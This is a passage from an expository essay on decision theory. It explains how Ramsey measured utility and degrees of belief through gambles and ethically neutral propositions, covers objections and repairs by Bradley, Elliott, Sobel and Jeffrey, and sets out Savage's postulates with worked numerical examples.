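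The experimenter can also use the table to predict Clara's response to gambles she hasn't yet been offered. The step from 60 to 100 dollars is worth 0.25, and so is the step from nothing to 10. Clara should therefore be indifferent between "100 dollars if heads, nothing if tails" and "60 dollars if heads, 10 dollars if tails". If she isn't, no utility scale fits all her answers.

This is an instance of a general theory of measurement that goes back to the German mathematician Otto Hölder. According to Bradley, the theory shows that if comparisons between differences obey certain rules, one can assign numbers to the things compared, and the numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Ramsey's contribution was to get the comparisons from preferences between gambles. Bradley thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work, but Suppes thinks this unlikely and is surprised that Ramsey,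 given his interests, knew so little of the literature on measurement.

### The credence in rain

The experimenter now offers Clara 100 dollars if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. She finds this as good as 10 dollars for sure. Suppose for the moment that money is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If c is her credence in rain, the gamble has an expected utility of c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c. The 10 dollars have a utility of 0.25, so her credence in rain is 0.25.

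Her betting quotient in money is 10/100, or 0.10. The two figures differ because her utility curve bends so sharply that the first 10 dollars are worth as much to her as the last 40. De Finetti would have tried to avoid the bend by using small stakes, but Ramsey could use stakes of any size because he measured it.

In general, if Clara is indifferent between a sure prize S and a gamble that gives W if p is true and L if it is false, Ramsey defined her credence in p as

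c = [u(S) − u(L)] / [u(W) − u(L)].

An observer gets this fraction by finding an agent's point of indifference, but the fraction alone can't separate credence from utility. Ramsey's experimenter can use it because he has already measured every utility on the right-hand side.

The definition applies to any proposition that could turn out either way, whether or not it is neutral. Ramsey explained this in another footnote, which requires W to include the truth of p and L to include its falsity. In Clara's case, the winning prize is "100 dollars and rain" and the losing prize is "nothing and no rain". The winning prize already includes rain, so u(W & p) is u(W). In the exchange test, each prize had to come both with p and without it, so p had to be neutral to ensure that the prize was worth the same each time. Here W comes only with p and L only without it, so p need not be neutral.

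Now suppose that rain does affect what money is worth to Clara. She would spend it on taxis, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, although with no extra money she doesn't mind the weather. Her credence in rain is still 0.25. On the scale above, 100 dollars whatever the weather has a utility of 1, which must be the average of its utility on wet and dry days, weighted by her credences. Its utility is therefore 1.6 on a wet day and 0.8 on a dry one, since 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1. The gamble "100 dollars if it rains, otherwise nothing" then has an expected utility of 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4, and Clara might find it as good as 20 dollars for sure. If the experimenter gave the winning prize a utility of 1, he would wrongly put her credence at 0.4.

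In his footnote, Ramsey says to measure "100 dollars and rain" as a prize in its own right, using the coin. If the coin lands heads, Clara gets 100 dollars and rain, and if it lands tails she gets nothing. She finds this gamble as good as a sure sum with a utility of 0.8, so 100 dollars with rain has a utility of 1.6. Dividing 0.4 by 1.6 gives 0.25, the right answer.

This is how Ramsey avoids the problem that Anna and Ben posed. Tsakas's method for changing an agent's credences and utilities together, without changing any choices, works when the observer sees only gambles on the uncertain event. Ramsey's experimenter can also include the event in the prizes of a gamble on something else. Suppose Anna and Ben are each offered a gamble that gives them 100 dollars with p true if the coin lands heads, and 100 dollars with p false if it lands tails. Anna doesn't care if the two prizes are swapped,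 but Ben does, even though they both treat every bet on p the same way. But nobody can provide a wet day as a prize, so Clara has to imagine that the experimenter could, and the reliability of her answers depends on how well she can imagine it.

Ramsey noted that the fraction must be the same whichever prizes the experimenter uses. If money is again worth the same to Clara in any weather, "60 dollars if it rains, 10 dollars if it doesn't" should have an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Suppose she finds it as good as 18 dollars, and earlier questions have put 18 dollars at 0.375. The formula gives (0.375 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), which is 0.25 again. If she had found it as good as 30 dollars instead, the formula would have given 0.5, and she would have had two credences in rain. Ramsey assumed that this doesn't happen. Elliott makes this assumption an explicit axiom in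 a version of the theorem for finitely many outcomes, and the resulting credences are unique.

### The eight axioms

Ramsey listed eight conditions under which he thought a utility scale would exist. In plain words, they are:

1. There is at least one ethically neutral proposition in which the subject has credence one half.
2. All such propositions are interchangeable, so two gambles that are equally good on one of them are equally good on another. Also, if the difference between A and B equals the difference between C and D, she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers C to D, and is indifferent between A and B exactly when she is indifferent between C and D.
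3. If she is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, she is indifferent between X and Z.
4. If one difference in value equals a second, and the second equals a third, the first equals the third.
5. For any outcomes A, B and C, there is an outcome D such that the difference between A and D equals the difference between B and C. Any others that would do are exactly as good as D.
6. For any two outcomes, there is one whose value is exactly halfway between them, and any others that would do are exactly as good.
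7. "Any progression has a limit (ordinal)." Ramsey called this the axiom of continuity.
8. An Archimedean axiom, which Ramsey named but didn't state. Its usual purpose is to ensure that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

Axioms 2, 3 and 4 rule out certain patterns of choice. Suppose the experimenter replaces the coin with a die and pays out on even numbers. Clara still thinks the chances are equal and doesn't care how the die lands, but she now finds "100 dollars or nothing" as good as 25 dollars, when with the coin she found it as good as 30. She would then violate axiom 2, and her utilities would depend on which device the experimenter used.

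Clara finds "100 dollars or 30 dollars" on the coin as good as 60 dollars, so the step in value from 60 to 100 equals the step from 30 to 60. If she also finds "60 dollars or 10 dollars" as good as 30, the step from 30 to 60 equals the step from 10 to 30. Axiom 4 then requires the step from 60 to 100 to equal the step from 10 to 30, so she must be indifferent between "100 dollars if heads, 10 if tails" and "60 dollars if heads, 30 if tails".

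It may not be irrational of her to prefer one of these, even though doing so violates axiom 4. Bradley can find no justification for the axiom except that it makes differences in value meaningful, and he doubts that anyone would accept it as a rule of reason without already accepting expected utility. He thinks the axioms do much better as conditions for measurement. Someone who violates axiom 4 has no utility scale for the experimenter to find.

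Axioms 1, 5 and 6 are structural, meaning they require enough propositions or outcomes to exist. They are very demanding. There must be infinitely many prizes between nothing and 10 dollars, including one with a utility of 0.125, one with a utility of 0.0625, and so on. A subject could satisfy every other axiom and still fail axiom 6 because there is no coin smaller than a cent.

Nobody is sure what Ramsey meant by axiom 7. Elliott mentions one guess, that every gamble has a sure outcome exactly as good. The ratio formula needs an assumption of this kind because it starts from a sure prize that is as good as the gamble.

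Suppes points out that all eight axioms are about measuring utility. Ramsey gave no separate axioms for belief, because once he had utilities he could define credence with the ratio formula.

### Conditional credence and the laws of probability

Ramsey wanted to show that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and for this he needed credences in one proposition given another. He defined them with gambles that have three prizes. Suppose the subject is indifferent between these two options:

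- X if q is true, and Z if q is false;
- W if p and q are both true, L if q is true and p false, and Z if q is false.

Her credence in p given q is then [u(X) − u(L)] / [u(W) − u(L)]. Both options give Z if q is false, so that case can't affect her choice. In de Finetti's conditional bets, refunding the stake when q is false has the same effect.

Let q be rain, and let p be the proposition that Clara's train is late. She finds "30 dollars if it rains, otherwise nothing" exactly as good as "100 dollars if it rains and the train is late, otherwise nothing". Her credence that the train will be late given rain is therefore 0.5.

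Ramsey warned that this isn't the credence she would have if she learned that it was raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone about to draw a card from a pile with two red kings and one black king. Her credence that the card is red, given that it is a king, is 2/3. But if she draws a king and looks at it, she will see its colour, and her credence that it is red won't be 2/3.

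The first law that follows is that the credences in p and not-p must add up to 1. The gamble "W if p, L if not" is also the gamble "L if not-p, W if p", and the experimenter can apply the ratio formula to either description. For Clara's bet on rain, the first description gives a credence in rain of (0.25 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.25, and the second gives a credence in no rain of (0.25 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 0.75. In general, the two fractions are [u(S) − u(L)]/[u(W) − u(L)] and [u(W) − u(S)]/[u(W) − u(L)], which add up to 1. The same argument, applied to the options that define conditional credence, shows that the credences in p given q and in not-p given q also add up to 1.

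Deriving the multiplication law takes one more step. By the definition of Clara's credence in lateness given rain, the experimenter can replace "100 dollars if it rains and the train is late" with "30 dollars if it rains", which has an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. By the ratio formula, 0.125 is also her credence that it will rain and the train will be late. So her credence in both together is her credence in rain multiplied by her credence in lateness given rain. The same reasoning works for any p and q if one sets the utility of W at 1 and of L and Z at 0.

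Ramsey's last law is that the credences in "p and q" and "p and not-q" add up to the credence in p. Clara has a credence of 0.125 in rain with a late train and 0.125 in rain with a punctual one, so her credence in rain is 0.25. The law follows from the rule that the credences in p given q and not-p given q add up to 1. Multiplying both sides by the credence in q and then swapping p and q gives the law. The usual addition rule for two propositions that can't both be true follows from this law.

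Ramsey wrote that if someone broke these laws, their choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", and a cunning bettor could make a book against them. Ramsey gave no further details, but suppose Clara had a credence of 0.25 in rain and 0.65 in no rain. If the experimenter described the gamble as a bet on rain, it would be worth 0.25 to her. If he described it as a bet against dry weather, it would be worth 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. He could sell it to her for 0.35 under the second description and buy it back for 0.25 under the first.

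### What Ramsey left unproved

Ramsey stated that his axioms guarantee a utility scale, but he didn't prove it. He chose not to fill in the details because he thought it would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Elliott calls the result a conjecture, though he thinks something close to these axioms would be enough. Suppes judges the axioms "essentially correct".

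Ramsey's proof of the probability laws repeatedly replaces one prize with another of equal utility, and each prize must include the truth or falsity of the relevant proposition. He therefore assumed, in passing, that for every proposition p and every level of value, there is a world with that value in which p is true and another in which p is false. Bradley says that this assumption is inconsistent with Ramsey's own framework. A problem could arise if p is the proposition that the world turns out better than some outcome X, because p is then false in every complete world that is worse than X.

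Bradley repairs the argument by using ordinary propositions instead of complete worlds. He assumes that for any P and Q there is some further circumstance R such that P together with R is exactly as good as Q. However good something is on average, we can imagine circumstances in which it isn't good. Losing one's job is usually bad, but it could be as good as a pay rise if it led to a better job. Bradley considers this assumption easy to defend, and it lets him prove that the credences are probabilities.

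The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that Ramsey's definition of credence already presupposes the law that credences in p and not-p add up to 1. The experimenter gets the ratio formula by giving the losing prize a weight of 1 − c, so he assumes the law before he asks the subject anything. If Clara gave rain a weight of 0.25 and dry weather a weight of 0.65, the formula would still assign her two credences that add up to 1. Ramsey's argument therefore shows that credences obey the laws of probability only if people maximise expected utility, an assumption he had accepted as an approximation.

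The same assumption fixes the size of the number. Elliott discusses an example by the philosopher Lyle Zynda, who replaced each credence with nine times itself plus one. Clara's credence in rain becomes 3.25 and her credence in no rain becomes 7.75. Zynda also changed the decision rule to subtract 1 from each number before multiplying by the utilities. Her bet on rain is now worth 2.25 instead of 0.25, but the sure 10 dollars are also worth nine times as much, so none of her choices change. Zynda concluded that much of the numerical information in a credence is an artefact of how we represent it. Elliott replies that we could just as well measure mass, force and acceleration in strange units and rewrite Newton's law to match. The number 0.25 has a definite meaning once we choose a rule for combining credences with utilities, and Ramsey chose expected utility.

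In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript from 1929, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his theory and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. He no longer had to defend a psychology he had himself described as discarded, but this change doesn't explain why a consistent person should satisfy axiom 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Ramsey gave no reason to think that even one ethically neutral proposition exists, and someone who cared at least a little about how everything turned out wouldn't be contradicting herself.

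## Whether ethically neutral propositions exist

Ramsey's first axiom says that at least one ethically neutral proposition exists in which the subject has a credence of one half. Elliott warns that the whole system collapses if no such proposition exists. Later theorists adopted the assumption. Suppes recalls that he and the philosopher Donald Davidson used Ramsey's idea extensively in the 1950s, in both experiments and theory.

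Ethical neutrality is surprisingly hard to define exactly. On one natural definition, no proposition that could turn out either way is neutral for anyone with ordinary preferences, even though most people don't care how a coin lands.

### The same prize on both sides of the coin

Neutrality would be unnecessary if Clara's prize for heads were always a complete world in which the coin lands heads, and her prize for tails a complete world in which it lands tails. Each prize's value would then already include whatever she feels about how the coin lands, just as the value of "100 dollars and rain" includes her feelings about the rain. But the exchange test also requires a gamble with the two prizes swapped, and a world in which the coin lands heads can't be the prize when it lands tails.

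Could the experimenter make the offer anyway, and simply ask Clara how much she would like it? Elliott shows that this leads to a contradiction. Take three complete worlds: heads with 100 dollars, heads with nothing, and tails with nothing. Clara doesn't care about the coin, so their utilities are 1, 0 and 0. The step from heads with nothing to heads with 100 dollars is worth as much to her as the step from tails with nothing to heads with 100 dollars. By Ramsey's definition of equal differences, she should therefore be indifferent between these gambles:

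- heads with 100 dollars if the coin lands heads, and tails with nothing if it lands tails;
- heads with nothing if the coin lands heads, and heads with 100 dollars if it lands tails.

The top gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. The bottom one gives her nothing if the coin lands heads and a world in which the coin lands both heads and tails if it lands tails. For the two gambles to be equally good, this impossible prize must have a utility of 1. If the sum had been 30 dollars, the prize would have needed a utility of 0.5. According to Elliott, the only consistent solution is to treat different impossibilities as different objects of desire, so that someone might like being a married bachelor more than being a square circle.

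Ramsey instead left some outcomes undefined with respect to p. Elliott calls such an outcome a near-world. It amounts to "one or other of these two worlds", where the two worlds differ only in whether p is true. The experimenter can now offer 100 dollars on either side of the coin, but p must be neutral to ensure the prize is worth the same on both. Ramsey therefore needed neutrality only because he had left the outcomes incomplete.

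### Money riding on a trivial fact

By Ramsey's own definition, p is neutral if the subject values equally any two worlds that differ only in whether p is true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel doubted that any proposition meets this definition. His example was the proposition that Dan Quayle, a former US vice-president, has an even number of hairs on his head. Sobel didn't care about Quayle's hair except in "worlds in which I have bet money on this proposition!" Since people can bet on anything, he concluded that no atomic proposition is neutral for any of us.

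Elliott replies that the definition compares worlds that agree about everything except p, so every bet pays the same in each. Suppose Sobel has bet on an even number, the number is even, and he receives 100 dollars. Ramsey compares this with a world in which the number is odd and Sobel still receives 100 dollars, rather than one in which the number is odd and he loses, so Sobel has the same amount of money in both worlds being compared.

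This answers the objection as Sobel stated it, but not for someone who minds how she got the money. In the world with an odd number of hairs, the bettor collects on a bet she has lost. If she would rather have won it fairly, the number of hairs Quayle has affects how she values the two worlds. Most people would hardly mind, but Ramsey's definition covers every pair of worlds without exception.

Elliott's reply also assumes that some world differs from the original one only in whether p is true. This assumption comes from Wittgenstein's logical atomism, the theory that atomic propositions are independent of one another. Everyday propositions are not independent in this way. If a coin had landed tails instead of heads, a different face would be showing and the people watching would remember something different.

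Few philosophers now accept atomism, and without it the definition has no clear meaning. Even with atomism, the definition gives strange results for compound propositions, because it counts them as neutral only if all their atomic parts are. Suppose that "heads" and "rain" are both atomic, and that Clara cares about the rain but not about the coin. Then "heads" is neutral for her, but "heads, and it either rains or doesn't" is not, although the two are true in exactly the same circumstances. Elliott credits this point to the philosopher Rachael Briggs.

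### Heads and a fortune, or tails and a kick

Bradley gives a definition that doesn't need atoms. He starts from a difficulty much like Sobel's. Let p be the proposition that the next card is an ace, and consider the prospect "100 dollars if the next card is an ace". If p is true, this prospect amounts to getting 100 dollars, so p matters to how Clara values it. The same is true of any other proposition, so Bradley accepts that nothing is neutral towards every prospect. He thinks Ramsey only needs propositions that are neutral towards other propositions, as opposed to conditional prospects. On his definition, p is neutral if, for every proposition Q, the subject is indifferent between Q, Q with p true, and Q with p false. (Elliott adds that Q must leave p open.)

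If Q is "there are dogs" and p is "the coin lands heads", the definition seems to give the right answer. Clara is presumably equally happy for there to be dogs whether the coin lands heads or tails.

But one can also write a bet as an ordinary proposition. Elliott, who thanks Briggs and Alan Hájek for the point, takes Q to be this:

- the coin lands heads and I receive 100,000 dollars, or it doesn't land heads and I get kicked in the shins.

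Q doesn't settle how the coin lands. If we add that it lands heads, only the 100,000 dollars remains, and if we add that it doesn't, only the kick remains. Suppose Clara gives the money a utility of 10 and the kick a utility of −1, and that, given Q, she thinks the two cases equally likely. Q is then worth 4.5 to her, Q with heads is worth 10, and Q without heads is worth −1. Bradley's definition requires all three to be equal, so the proposition that the coin lands heads isn't ethically neutral.

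The same problem arises if we replace the coin with something duller. One can build a similar Q from the number of Quayle's hairs or from a dust storm on Mars, Bradley's own example of something that doesn't influence his earthly concerns. Therefore, only propositions that are certain to be true or certain to be false meet the definition, and they meet it trivially but are useless for the exchange test.

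Bradley accepted that perhaps no proposition is truly neutral, but he thought some were clearly good approximations, and that assuming neutral propositions exist was not too demanding for such an idealised theory. Elliott replies that no proposition "even comes close". He is right about the definition as Bradley wrote it, because the gap between 10 and −1 is too large to count as an approximation. But an experimenter need not use Q as a prize. If the prizes are ordinary things like money, a coin toss may well be close to neutral, which is probably the kind of case Bradley had in mind.

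### Neutral towards the prizes in use

Elliott refines Bradley's definition by requiring neutrality only towards the outcomes in the experimenter's set that leave p open. The proposition about the fortune and the kick is then not a counterexample, provided it isn't one of the outcomes. It probably isn't, because Ramsey's outcomes are so specific.

However, this doesn't show that any neutral propositions exist. That depends on which outcomes are in the set, and Ramsey left this vague. If no outcome in the set leaves p open, p counts as neutral by default, but then no prize can be paired with both p and not-p. If many outcomes leave p open, the subject has to be indifferent about p in all of those cases.

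Ramsey needed more than his first axiom. To place an outcome on the utility scale by his method, the experimenter must be able to offer it if a neutral proposition is true, or if that proposition is false. So for every outcome, there must be a neutral proposition with a credence of one half whose truth the outcome doesn't settle. One coin toss isn't enough, because some outcomes may already settle how the coin lands.

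Since neither rationality nor expected utility theory requires anyone to satisfy Ramsey's axiom, Elliott looks for another reason to think that most people do and finds none. This verdict seems a little harsh. As Elliott himself mentions, people sometimes use coin tosses to make decisions partly because they don't care how the coin lands. That is reasonable evidence that they are neutral about the toss when everyday things are at stake, but much weaker evidence that they would be neutral about it in every possible future in Ramsey's set.

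Sobel proposed that the proposition only has to be neutral towards the outcomes being compared, of which there are at most four in any comparison of two differences in value. To find out whether the step from 60 to 100 dollars is worth as much to Clara as the step from nothing to 10, the experimenter needs a coin that is neutral towards 100 dollars, 60 dollars, 10 dollars and nothing. If one of the prizes were a ticket to a match in which the same toss decided who kicked off, he could use a die for that comparison and go back to the coin for the next. Sobel's axiom is that a suitable proposition exists for every four worlds. But his definition of neutrality towards a world still relies on atomism, and Elliott thinks it is simpler to do without neutrality altogether.

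Another option would be to ask the subject directly whether she thinks p exactly as likely as not-p. Elliott rejects this because it makes most of Ramsey's method redundant. If we could learn how she ranks all propositions by likelihood, and her ranking were orderly enough, we could work out her credences without looking at her preferences.

### Prizes of equal value

In his 2017 theorem, Elliott goes back to complete worlds. A gamble on p gives a world in which p is true if p is true, and a world in which p is false otherwise. The exchange test therefore can't swap the same two prizes between p and not-p, but it can use equally good prizes instead.

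Suppose Eva values money exactly as Ben does, so a dollar is worth 2 units of utility to her if p is true and 2/3 of a unit if p is false. Her credence in p is 0.5, while his is 0.25. Ramsey's exchange test, used carelessly, gave Ben a credence of one half, and it gives the wrong result for Eva too. She prefers 100 dollars if p (expected utility 0.5 × 200 = 100) to 100 dollars if not-p (expected utility about 33), which wrongly suggests that her credence in p is more than one half.

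Elliott's experimenter begins by asking Eva to compare whole futures. He learns that she is indifferent between the two prizes in each column of this table:

| | Better prize | Worse prize |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | 30 dollars | 5 dollars |
| p is false | 90 dollars | 15 dollars |

The better prizes are each worth 60 units to her and the worse ones 10, although the experimenter doesn't know these numbers. He then offers her a choice between two gambles:

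- 30 dollars if p is true, and 15 dollars if it is false;
- 5 dollars if p is true, and 90 dollars if it is false.

The top gamble gives her the better prize if p is true, and the bottom one gives it to her if p is false. She is indifferent between them, so if c is her credence in p,

60c + 10(1 − c) = 10c + 60(1 − c).

This simplifies to 100c = 50, so c is one half. The actual utilities make no difference. If the better prizes are worth x and the worse ones y, the equation becomes (2c − 1)(x − y) = 0, as in Ramsey's proof. But here p doesn't have to be neutral, and for Eva it isn't, because she cares a good deal about whether p is true when she has money to spend.

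Ben finds the same pairs of prizes equally good, so the experimenter can offer him the same gambles. The top gamble has an expected utility of 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5, and the bottom one has 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 60 = 47.5. Ben prefers the bottom one, so the experimenter correctly concludes that he thinks p is less likely than not.

No bet on p with money prizes can distinguish Ben from Anna, but Elliott's test can, because the experimenter also asks Ben to compare getting 30 dollars with p true to getting 90 dollars with p false. Anna, who values a dollar equally whether p is true or false, would choose the 90 dollars. But the experimenter still needs the powers that Ramsey gave him, or a subject who can imagine that the experimenter has them.

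Elliott builds the utility scale in the same way. When Ramsey's definition of equal differences requires a prize that doesn't fit its side of the gamble, the experimenter substitutes an equally good one. The experimenter can also use different propositions for the two gambles he is comparing, provided the subject has a credence of one half in each. Once he has the scale, he calculates credences with Ramsey's formula.

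### What the theorem asks for instead

Elliott's second axiom plays the role of Ramsey's first. It requires that for any two worlds there is a proposition with a credence of one half, a world exactly as good as the first in which this proposition is true, and a world exactly as good as the second in which it is false. Since the two original worlds may be equally good, or even the same world, the axiom implies that every level of value is shared by at least two worlds that differ in whether some proposition with a credence of one half is true.

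Elliott argues that this is plausible by imagining a world much like ours in which someone far away once tossed a fair coin and it landed heads. Nobody bet on the toss or paid attention to it, and it had no significant effect on history. A second world is essentially the same except that the coin landed tails. Someone with no interest in coin tosses will presumably find the two worlds equally good, even if the same toss is very important to her in other worlds, for instance because her savings depend on it.

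The axiom can also hold for someone who always cares at least a little about how a coin lands, so that no coin is neutral for her. Suppose she finds heads with 100 dollars exactly as good as tails with 101. Elliott's method can still use the coin, as long as something else she values can make up the difference exactly.

A subject with one favourite future would violate the axiom, because no other world would be as good. Elliott thinks such cases are rare and would not be disastrous. Some differences in value could not be compared, but the rest of the scale would remain. He expects a weaker theorem could leave the affected utilities and credences unspecified, or confine them to a range.

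The theorem shares some problems with Ramsey's. Every gamble must have an outcome exactly as good as it, so there must be infinitely many outcomes, as Elliott points out. The outcomes are also complete worlds, and nobody can picture even one of these in all its detail. But Elliott's proof also works if the outcomes are less specific propositions, such as "30 dollars and p", and the example of Eva uses this version. The second axiom then requires equally good propositions instead of equally good worlds.

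The credences Elliott derives don't have to obey the laws of probability. Even if Clara satisfies all nine axioms, and her credence in each proposition comes out the same whichever prizes the experimenter uses, she might value a bet on "rain and a late train" more than the same bet on rain. Elliott can rule this out by adding the condition that a bet on a proposition is never worth more than the same bet on something that follows from it. A second condition, that a gamble is worth the same whether one describes it as a bet on p or as a bet on not-p, makes her credences in p and not-p add up to 1. He finds it hard to guarantee the full addition law without assuming it or bringing in more complicated gambles.

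Elliott considers it an advantage that his method doesn't assume people's credences obey the laws of probability, since ordinary people's credences probably don't. But Ramsey wanted to show that these laws are the logic of partial belief. Elliott's theorem gives Ramsey a better way of measuring belief, but he would still need a separate argument for that claim.

### When the offer changes the opinion

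Jeffrey's objection is about how the offers affect the subject, and none of these repairs answers it. To measure how much Clara values 100 dollars with rain, the experimenter might offer her a gamble that gives her 100 dollars and a wet day if the coin lands heads, and no money and a dry day if it lands tails. If she believes he can control the weather and will carry out the gamble, she must think rain exactly as likely as heads, so her credence in rain rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If he then used a bet on rain to measure that credence, Ramsey's formula would correctly give 0.5, but he would be measuring a credence that his offer had created.

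Ordinary bets can have a milder effect of this kind. If a stranger offers to sell Clara a ticket on a merger at a low price, she may suspect that he knows the merger will fail. The exchange test is less likely to change her credence, because the experimenter offers the same prizes both ways round and lets her choose, which gives no hint about whether he expects the proposition to be true. But to measure her credence in the merger, he also has to offer her a choice between a bet on it and a particular sure prize, and she may take the terms as evidence about whether the merger will happen.

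Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes two kinds of measurement, assigning numbers to represent beliefs and finding out empirically what someone believes. Jeffrey's objection is a problem for the second. Clara's preferences between possible futures might fix her credence in rain at 0.25 even if every attempt to discover those preferences changed her mind about the weather.

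Bradley tries to save the empirical process too, by having the subject choose as if the offers were real. He reasons that if Clara has to work out what she would choose in a situation she knows to be imaginary, the experimenter may as well ask her what she would prefer instead of observing her choices. The experimenter could ask whether she would rather it were true that a Labour election win brings sunshine and a Labour defeat brings rain, or the other way round. From enough answers like this, he could work out her credences without asking how strongly she believes anything.

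This makes the method depend on language and self-knowledge. Bradley says that recording choices is "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers", but only a creature that can reflect on its own preferences can answer questions about them.

Elliott suggests instructing the subject not to change her credences in any relevant proposition, and he thinks the reply works to the extent that people can follow such requests. Clara would have to imagine an experimenter who makes the weather depend on a coin, and then ignore him when she considers an ordinary bet on rain. If she doesn't fully manage this and her credence rises from 0.25 to 0.3, her answers about rain may still be consistent with one another, and the experimenter will record 0.3.

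## Savage's axioms and the probability they yield

Ramsey's experimenter had to offer whole futures, including some that only an almighty being could provide. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) did without an ethically neutral proposition and measured probabilities before utilities, reversing Ramsey's order. He ranked events by asking which of two a subject would rather have a prize depend on, then turned this ranking into numbers, which he took to be her probabilities. He considered Ramsey's essays close in spirit to the first five chapters of his own book.

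### States, acts and consequences

Savage explained his terms with the example of an omelet. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish making it. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and he doesn't know whether it is good.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
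| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The columns are states of the world, and an event is any set of states. The entries are consequences, or prizes. Each row is an act, which assigns a prize to every state. If the man also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, there are four states instead of two.

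Savage's subject has to rank every act, and every way of filling in a row counts as an act. One such row has a six-egg omelet in both columns, although nobody can make a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one.

### The seven postulates

Savage wanted his postulates mainly as rules "to police my own decisions for consistency", and only secondarily as predictions of what people do. They also make measurement possible. In plain words, they are:

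- P1: The subject can compare any two acts, and her preferences never go round in a circle. Without an orderly ranking of acts, no credences and utilities could reproduce her choices.
- P2: If two acts give the same prizes whenever some event fails to happen, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared prizes are. This lets an experimenter study her preferences given the event while ignoring everything else.
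- P3: If she prefers one prize to another, she also prefers it given any event, unless she regards the event as virtually impossible. The experimenter then knows which prize is better in every state.
- P4: If she would rather have a good prize depend on event A than on event B, she would also choose A for any other pair of a better and a worse prize. Her ranking of events is then the same whatever the stakes.
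- P5: She prefers at least one prize to another. This excludes the Zen monk, whose choices reveal nothing about his credences.
- P6: If she prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the world into finitely many events so small that changing the prize of either act in any one of them, even to something wonderful or terrible, leaves her preference as it was. This is the postulate that turns a ranking of events into numbers.
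- P7: If every prize an act could give is at least as good as some other act taken as a whole, then so is the act itself, and likewise for "at least as bad". P7 adds nothing to the measurement of credence, but extends expected utility to acts with infinitely many possible prizes.

Savage defended P1 by introspection. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and he had no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences.

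Decision theorists now usually call P2 the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced the idea with a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Apart perhaps from P1, Savage knew of no other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

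P3 seems easier to violate. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both, and prefers the suit. If he learned that the picnic wouldn't be near water, he would prefer the racket. Savage replied that buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, and that the consequences are experiences such as "a refreshing swim with friends". Under this description, the news changes what buying the suit will lead to, but not how much he likes swimming.

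Even a ranking of three options is hard to observe. If a hot man chooses a swim over a shower and a beer, the experimenter can't find out whether he prefers the shower to the beer, because the prospect of a swim may change which of those he wants. Savage describes a method he learned from the statistician W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three options, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. He then has a reason to give his true ranking, provided he doesn't care about the draw itself.

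### Ranking events by likelihood

In Savage's illustration, a man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox. An experimenter invites him to pick one, promises him a dollar if it is good, and will replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. If the man picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that he thinks it more likely to be good than the white one. Because both eggs will be replaced, the man has no stake in their condition apart from the dollar, much as if it were ethically neutral for him.

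To see why this works, let W be the better prize and L the worse one, and let c(A) and c(B) be the subject's credences in two events. She prefers to have W depend on A when

c(A) × u(W) + [1 − c(A)] × u(L) > c(B) × u(W) + [1 − c(B)] × u(L).

Moving everything to the left gives

[c(A) − c(B)] × [u(W) − u(L)] > 0.

W is better than L, so the last bracket is positive and c(A) must be larger than c(B). The experimenter doesn't need to know how much better W is. The curvature of the utility function makes no difference here because both options have the same two prizes. De Finetti compared a ticket with a sum of money, so he had to keep his stakes small.

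By P4, the man with the eggs should make the same choice for a penny as for a dollar. Savage granted that the man might not bother to think for a penny. He proposed to deal with this "by deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", while admitting that this is far from true in complicated situations. Ramsey saw the same difficulty in bets on trifles.

P2 ensures that comparisons of likelihood are additive. Suppose the subject would rather have the prize depend on rain than on snow. If the experimenter offers to pay out on a dry, windy day too, whichever she picks, she should still choose rain. The added event overlaps with neither rain nor snow and changes both acts in the same way, so it can't reverse her ranking.

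### From a ranking to a number

A ranking doesn't yet show whether Dora's credence in rain is 0.3 or 0.4. To find out, the experimenter compares rain with events whose probabilities he can calculate. If he tosses a coin three times, for example, there are eight possible sequences of heads and tails. Dora doesn't mind which of them a prize depends on, so each has a probability of 1/8 for her.

He now offers her a choice between 100 dollars if it rains and 100 dollars if the coin produces one of two named sequences. She prefers the bet on rain, but no longer prefers it when he names three sequences. Her credence in rain is therefore more than 2/8 and at most 3/8, and more tosses would narrow this range.

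| Tosses | Possible sequences | Dora prefers rain to | but not to | Range for her credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 sequences | 3 sequences | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 32 | 9 sequences | 10 sequences | 0.281 to 0.313 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 307 sequences | 308 sequences | 0.2998 to 0.3008 |

With 32 sequences the range is 1/32 wide. The experimenter needs only five questions to find it, because he can start with 16 sequences and halve the range each time. With 1,024 sequences he needs ten. No finite number of questions will give him exactly 0.3, which is the limit of the ranges as the number of tosses grows.

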